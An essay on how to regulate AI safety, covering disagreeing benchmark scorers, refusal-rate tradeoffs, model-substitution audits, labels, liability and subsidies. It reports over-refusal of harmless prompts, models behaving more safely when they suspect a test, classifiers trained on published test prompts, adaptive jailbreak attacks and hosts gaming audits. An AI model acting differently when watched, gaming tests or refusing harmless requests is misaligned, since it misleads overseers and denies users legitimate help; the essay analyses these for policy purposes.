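An automated safety test usually has two parts, a set of prompts and a scorer, which is another AI model with instructions for judging the answers. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, examined how much each part matters. They had 13 open-weight models answer every prompt from five well-known tests once, then ran all five scorers on the same answers. The table shows approximate results for one set of prompts.

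| What the scorer counts as unsafe | Answers rated unsafe |
|---|---|
| Almost any answer at all | 97% |
| A specific and convincing answer | 45% |
| Anything that raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| Substantial help that breaks a provider's policy | 29% |
| Specific harmful details | 12% |

If a law allowed up to 20 per cent unsafe answers, these models would on average pass with the last scorer and fail with the other four. The results differ mainly because the scorers define harm differently, so legislators would have to choose a definition as well as a percentage.

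The choice of test mattered least for the best and worst models. One of Google's small models was among the three safest under every combination that Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked, and two models deliberately altered to remove their refusals were always among the four least safe. But a model adapted for finance moved across a range of nine places. So a low standard that removed only the worst models would give much the same result under almost any reasonable test. A high standard would exclude some models in the middle of the ranking, and a company that failed could point to another respectable test that it had passed.

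The tests produced similar rankings of models on fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. The sample is small, but it suggests that a regulator should start with fraud.

### Passing without getting safer

Developers can train a model or a filter on the test questions they expect. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten free safety classifiers on published prompts and 145 new ones. The classifier with the best overall score judged 91 per cent of the published prompts correctly, but only 34 per cent of the new ones. It had probably learned some of the published prompts in training. The new prompts may have been harder, but another classifier's score fell by only 6.5 points.

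A regulator could keep the test questions secret so that companies can't prepare for them. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety test that does this, run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The consortium also hides its scorer, because a company could otherwise use the scorer as its own filter and get a perfect mark. Developers may not tune a system to refuse the test's topics, and those who break the rules risk a permanent ban. A government would find this secrecy harder to defend, since a company whose product has been barred from sale will want to see the evidence. The government could publish each batch of questions after retiring it, but someone would then have to keep writing new ones. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports interviews with developers of safety tests, only one of whom said he regularly updated his test.

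Fixed questions also don't measure how well a model resists attackers who adapt. In a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, an automated attacker raised its success rate from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five rounds of revision. MLCommons later tested 39 models under attack, and none matched its ordinary safety rating.

A model may also behave better because it suspects a test. *SayDo* (2026) put models in control of simulated robots and gave them hazardous tasks. The cheap open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes where its reasoning showed this suspicion, and in 39 per cent of the others. If the suspicion caused the whole difference and arose in half of all episodes, a tester would measure about 32 per cent instead of 39. A gap that size could matter near a pass mark, but it wouldn't hide a dangerous model. The effect is uncertain,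 since the model sometimes recognised a test and acted dangerously anyway. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, cautions that models can be aware of a test in several distinct ways, so a single figure for awareness can mislead.

### Why a 95 per cent refusal rule needs a partner

Suppose a homework app gets 100,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful requests. A filter gives each message a suspicion score, and the app refuses any message that scores above a cut-off. A new law then requires the app to refuse 95 per cent of harmful requests. Its maker could comply by buying a better filter, or for free by lowering the cut-off.

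| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless messages refused | Harmless messages refused per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter, old cut-off | 79% | 4.5% | 4,400 |
| Old filter, lower cut-off | 95% | 19.6% | 19,400 |
| Better filter | 95% | 3.2% | 3,100 |

These figures assume that the scores follow bell curves, with the averages for harmful and harmless messages 2.5 standard deviations apart for the old filter and 3.5 for the better one. Lowering the cut-off stops about 160 more harmful requests a day but also turns away 15,000 more questions from pupils. The app now meets the law, but its maker has spent nothing on better distinguishing harmful messages from harmless ones.

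A second limit, on how many harmless messages the app may refuse, prevents this. If that limit is 5 per cent, as under China's rules, the old filter can catch only about 80 per cent of harmful messages, so the maker has to improve it.

Real models vary in this way. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no relationship between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave harmful answers. On one test, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to only 0.3 per cent of toxic prompts but refused 11 per cent of harmless ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did slightly better on the toxic prompts and refused under 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Both would pass a standard that limited only unsafe answers. Frequent refusal doesn't guarantee a good safety score either, since Airavata-7B, an Indian model, refused 41 per cent of harmless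 prompts and still answered nearly 12 per cent of the toxic ones unsafely.

The second limit, on unnecessary refusals, may be easier to enforce, because Hasan and Biswas's two AI judges agreed closely about those refusals and much less about harmful answers. But the result depends heavily on which harmless questions the regulator asks. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, give the example "Where can I shoot a good photo?", which a model may confuse with a question about shooting a person. On a set of 1,000 prompts chosen to look alarming in this way, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) found that a model refused 53 per cent before extra safety training. It refused 66 per cent after one kind of training and 99 per cent after another, although the two kinds gave similar protection against harmful requests. The model would have failed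 a 5 per cent limit on those prompts even before the extra training, so a regulator would do better to draw its questions from what people really ask.

An average refusal rate can also hide higher rates for prompts about particular groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused about 9 per cent of harmless prompts on a test about social groups, but 16 per cent of those that mentioned Jewish people. Its predecessor refused a user who had written only about being proud to be Jewish.

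### Testing what people actually use

Some protections exist only in the finished product, so a test of the model alone would miss them. ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, is a collection of settings, instructions and classifiers rather than a separate model. OpenAI applies them to accounts that it knows or suspects belong to someone aged 13 to 17.

Even a test of the product can mislead if the inspector uses a new account. The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families. The institute's testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent got an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The testers also told ChatGPT, on accounts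 registered to adults, that they were 13, and the accounts never switched to the teenage version.

Because AI products keep changing, a regulator could require the same tests to be repeated after every large change. The institute tested ChatGPT in July and early August, then ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts after the launch and found that some protections had got worse.

Deciding which changes should require a new test is harder. Under AILuminate's rules, a system that gets new instructions counts as untested, even if the underlying model is the same. If a law copied this rule, a small app would need a new test every time its owner edited a sentence of its instructions. The burden would be lighter if small edits needed only a quick automatic rerun, and only a new model or personality needed a full test.

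### Is it still the model that passed?

A discount host could pass a test with one model and secretly serve another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) formally defines this problem, known as model substitution. The replacement may be a smaller model, a compressed copy or a different model, and the host may switch just because its machines are busy.

Simple checks fail to show which model a host is running. A host can instruct a model to claim another name, so asking the model what it is doesn't establish its identity. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell an original model's text from that of a copy compressed to eight bits, the classifiers did no better than chance. A host can also swap models on only some requests, or recognise well-known test questions and answer those with the real model.

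Detection has improved since. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that runs the claimed model on the tester's own machine and calculates how unlikely each of the host's answers would be if that model had written it. Honest hosts use different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, and these make a whole batch of answers more or less unlikely. So the method first finds the temperature that best fits the batch, then counts the answers that are still very unlikely. It flags the host if the count out of 200 exceeds a threshold, which was between five and eight in the main tests.

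The researchers tested the method on mixtures in which a cheaper model had written 10 per cent of the answers. With 200 requests, it detected the swap at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and request types. Across 26 honest services, the highest false alarm rate was 6.9 per cent. One audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes of computing.

A single audit is too unreliable to justify a fine, but a regulator could audit a host every month with fresh questions and act only if at least six of the twelve audits raise a flag. A host that a single audit catches 69 per cent of the time would then face action about 95 per cent of the time. Even the honest service most prone to false flags would face action less than once in 10,000 years of audits. A year of audits would cost less than $2 in fees.

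The method was worst at detecting the previous release of the same model. When the researchers replaced Qwen3.8-27B with Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's own platform, the audit on long answers almost never detected the substitution, even with a quarter of the answers swapped. This is a serious gap because older models can be much easier to trick. The audit also needs the claimed model's parameters, so a regulator could check hosts of open-weight models, but only OpenAI could use it to check resellers of Luna.

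This makes a workable system possible for open-weight hosts. A regulator could approve a model once, let any host sell it, and audit hosts at random. The regulator would still have to send some harmful requests to check that a required classifier was switched on, because an audit of the model's identity doesn't cover the filters around it. Cai and colleagues suggest a stronger check that uses special hardware to certify which program ran. This works only if the host installs the hardware, so a law would have to require it, and the cost would burden small hosts most.

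### Labels, and whether anyone reads them

On 7 October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The institute had tested it with more than 4,000 prompts, some before and some after the launch of the teenage version. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, as promised. But it failed to refer users to crisis help in more than one in four of the cases that called for it, and it fell below the institute's 95 per cent threshold on three of the five severe harms that the institute treats as red lines.

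If that threshold had been a legal minimum, it would have barred the most popular chatbot from serving American teenagers. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, building skills or getting things done. A label lets families decide whether their teenagers use a chatbot. Mistakes by the rater also do less harm under a label, which is useful when five scorers can give five different answers.

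Families may not act on the label. In August 2025 MarketBeat reported that Common Sense called ChatGPT a "moderate risk" for teenagers. By that October the rating was "High Risk", according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*. ChatGPT kept growing, and by September 2026 it had more than a billion weekly users. This growth gives no sign that the warnings deterred people, though it is weak evidence because most users are adults. The institute wrote in *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. A rating on a website probably reaches even fewer families.

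Restaurant grades in Los Angeles did influence customers, but they were posted in the window, where people saw them while deciding where to eat. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a rating on an app store's download page, which still might not deter a teenager who wants a companion. Fortune (2026) cites a Common Sense study in which more than 70 per cent of American teenagers turned to chatbots for companionship, and a warning that an app is too much like a friend may attract some of them.

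Ratings also have to identify the specific product a person would use. MLCommons removed product names from the first results of its jailbreak test (*Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gives letter grades to whole companies, so a free user can't use them to compare Luna with Sol. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran its pre-launch tests on paid Plus accounts, so the comparison may not apply to families on the free tier.

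The institute's independence is also a concern, because some of the companies whose products it rates help to fund it. In January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) also announced that it and OpenAI would jointly support a Californian ballot measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would require age checks and ban the manipulation of children through emotional dependence. Nine months later the institute still gave OpenAI's product a damning rating, which is some evidence of its independence.

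Labels are likely to work better with professional buyers. A toy maker choosing between two models has good reason to read a safety grade, and a school can require one before buying. Labels also create a promise that a court can enforce. In *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens* (So, 2026), the campaigner Meetali Jain argued that nobody could hold OpenAI to its word if the company policed itself. A seller that advertises a model it doesn't run, or an alert that doesn't arrive, may be breaking consumer protection law regardless of the safety rules.

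### Liability when buyers underestimate the danger

Baniak and Grajzl (2014), in *Controlling Product Risks when Consumers are Heterogeneously Overconfident*, compare a minimum standard with strict liability, under which a seller pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. In their model many sellers compete, and buyers underestimate the risk to different degrees. Let *h* be the harm from an accident, λ the share of the true risk that a buyer perceives, and *d* the amount the seller expects to pay after an accident. Without any rule, sellers choose their safety spending as if an accident cost only λ*h*, because buyers won't pay to avoid a danger they don't see. Under strict liability they act as if it cost

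λ*h* + (1 − λ)*d*.

Liability therefore adds most when buyers see little of the risk and sellers expect to pay most of the damage.

Suppose a companion app is worth $30 a year to each user, before counting the risk of accidents, and a serious accident does $10,000 of harm. If the seller spends $1 a year per user on safety, each user has a 1 per cent chance of an accident that year, and this chance halves each time the spending doubles. The ideal spending is $10 per user, which leaves $10 of expected harm and a net benefit of $10. The table shows the net benefit per user for three groups of equal size, which perceive 100, 25 and 4 per cent of the risk respectively.

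| | Perceive all | Perceive a quarter | Perceive 4% | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $10.00 | $5.00 | −$22.00 | −$7.00 |
| Liability, seller expects to pay $2,500 | $10.00 | $8.27 | $5.81 | $24.08 |
| Liability, seller expects to pay $100 | $10.00 | $5.22 | −$17.13 | −$1.91 |
| Minimum standard alone | $10.00 | $5.00 | $0 | $15.00 |
| Minimum standard, plus $100 liability | $10.00 | $5.22 | $0 | $15.22 |

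Liability works much better than a standard if the seller expects to pay even a quarter of the damage. If it expects to pay 1 per cent, because it has few assets or victims rarely sue, liability changes almost nothing for the most trusting users. A standard that requires at least $3.82 of safety spending then works better, because it removes the app that does those users more harm than good. Adding liability helps a little more, since it gives companies that already meet the standard a reason to improve. Baniak and Grajzl prove that the combination works better than either rule alone whenever liability alone would leave some products on sale that do more harm than good.

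The model may understate the benefit of a minimum standard, because it assumes that people who lose a banned product buy nothing. In the example, the most trusting users would pay for an app with $10 of safety spending, since they barely notice any risk in either version. If they bought it, a floor of $10 would give everyone the ideal app and a sum of $30, more than any row in the table. However, a regulator would have to know in advance that $10 was the right amount, while courts would not.

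The model also leaves out harm to strangers. Buyers ignore that harm, so how much a seller spends to prevent it depends entirely on what the seller expects to pay for causing it. For a scam or a poisoning, that payment could be close to nothing.

Harm to users is easier to trace, because a chatbot leaves a transcript. MarketBeat reports that a Florida mother sued Character.AI in 2024 for the wrongful death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, alleging that its chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his suicide. The eight states suing OpenAI can also ask for its records. Even with a transcript, a family must show that the conversations caused the death, and the case does not help children whose parents never look at their chats.

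Lawmakers have begun to combine minimum standards with liability, an approach the model supports. California's Adam's Law sets rules for children's chatbots and lets an injured child sue. A law could require insurance for sellers that can't pay damages, but insurance requirements in child care reduced attendance without reliably reducing accidents.

### Paying for safety

A subsidy lowers the cost of safety without taking any service off the market. Free safety tools already exist, including the ten classifiers that Young tested and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. But Young found that some free classifiers caught fewer than a quarter of harmful prompts, and a host still has to pay to run a classifier on every message. A government could get more for its money by maintaining one good classifier and updating it as attacks change, which no small seller can afford to do alone.

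A government could also pay for testing. If checking a small app's own changes costs $20,000 a year, as in the earlier example, covering 500 apps would cost $10 million a year. That would keep many of them in business under a minimum standard.

Publicly funded access would help people who could no longer afford AI services if a minimum standard raised prices. At the high estimate of 3.6 cents per user a month, covering the extra safety costs for 10 million poorer users would cost about $4.3 million a year. But only the company knows its true costs, so it could ask for more than it needs. A grant also doesn't remove a seller's incentive to cause harm when the harm is profitable. A companion app that earns more when lonely users stay longer won't install a tool that tells them to log off, even if the tool is free.

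### Different harms, different tools

For wrong answers, labels and liability look better than a minimum standard. These errors mainly harm the user, who catches some of them, and a strict accuracy rule could lead a company to close its free tier. A label giving each tier's error rate on medical questions would cost almost nothing. Liability suits large providers because they can pay damages.

Labels work poorly against misuse and may backfire. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, points out that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so a public ranking may help them choose. FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak at $58 for the weakest of four leading models and more than $14,000 for the strongest two. It proposes a minimum standard of defences that competitors already use. Such a standard works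 better against misuse than labels or liability, because buyers have no reason to care about misuse and victims rarely know whom to sue. Public money for a shared classifier would make the standard cheaper for small hosts to meet.

Emotional dependence is the hardest harm to cover with a standard, because the user may like the product and no test measures dependence well. Specific bans, such as the one on romantic talk with children, are easier to enforce than a minimum test score. Liability can cover harmful designs that the bans don't, provided the company has money to pay damages. If it doesn't, frequent publicly funded testing is a better safeguard than the threat of a lawsuit.

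Talking toys need a minimum quality standard backed by paid testing, since parents can't hear most of the conversations and many makers are too small to sue. Discount companies that host AI models mainly need honest labels naming the model they run, enforced by random audits and fines for lying. They can then keep competing on price.
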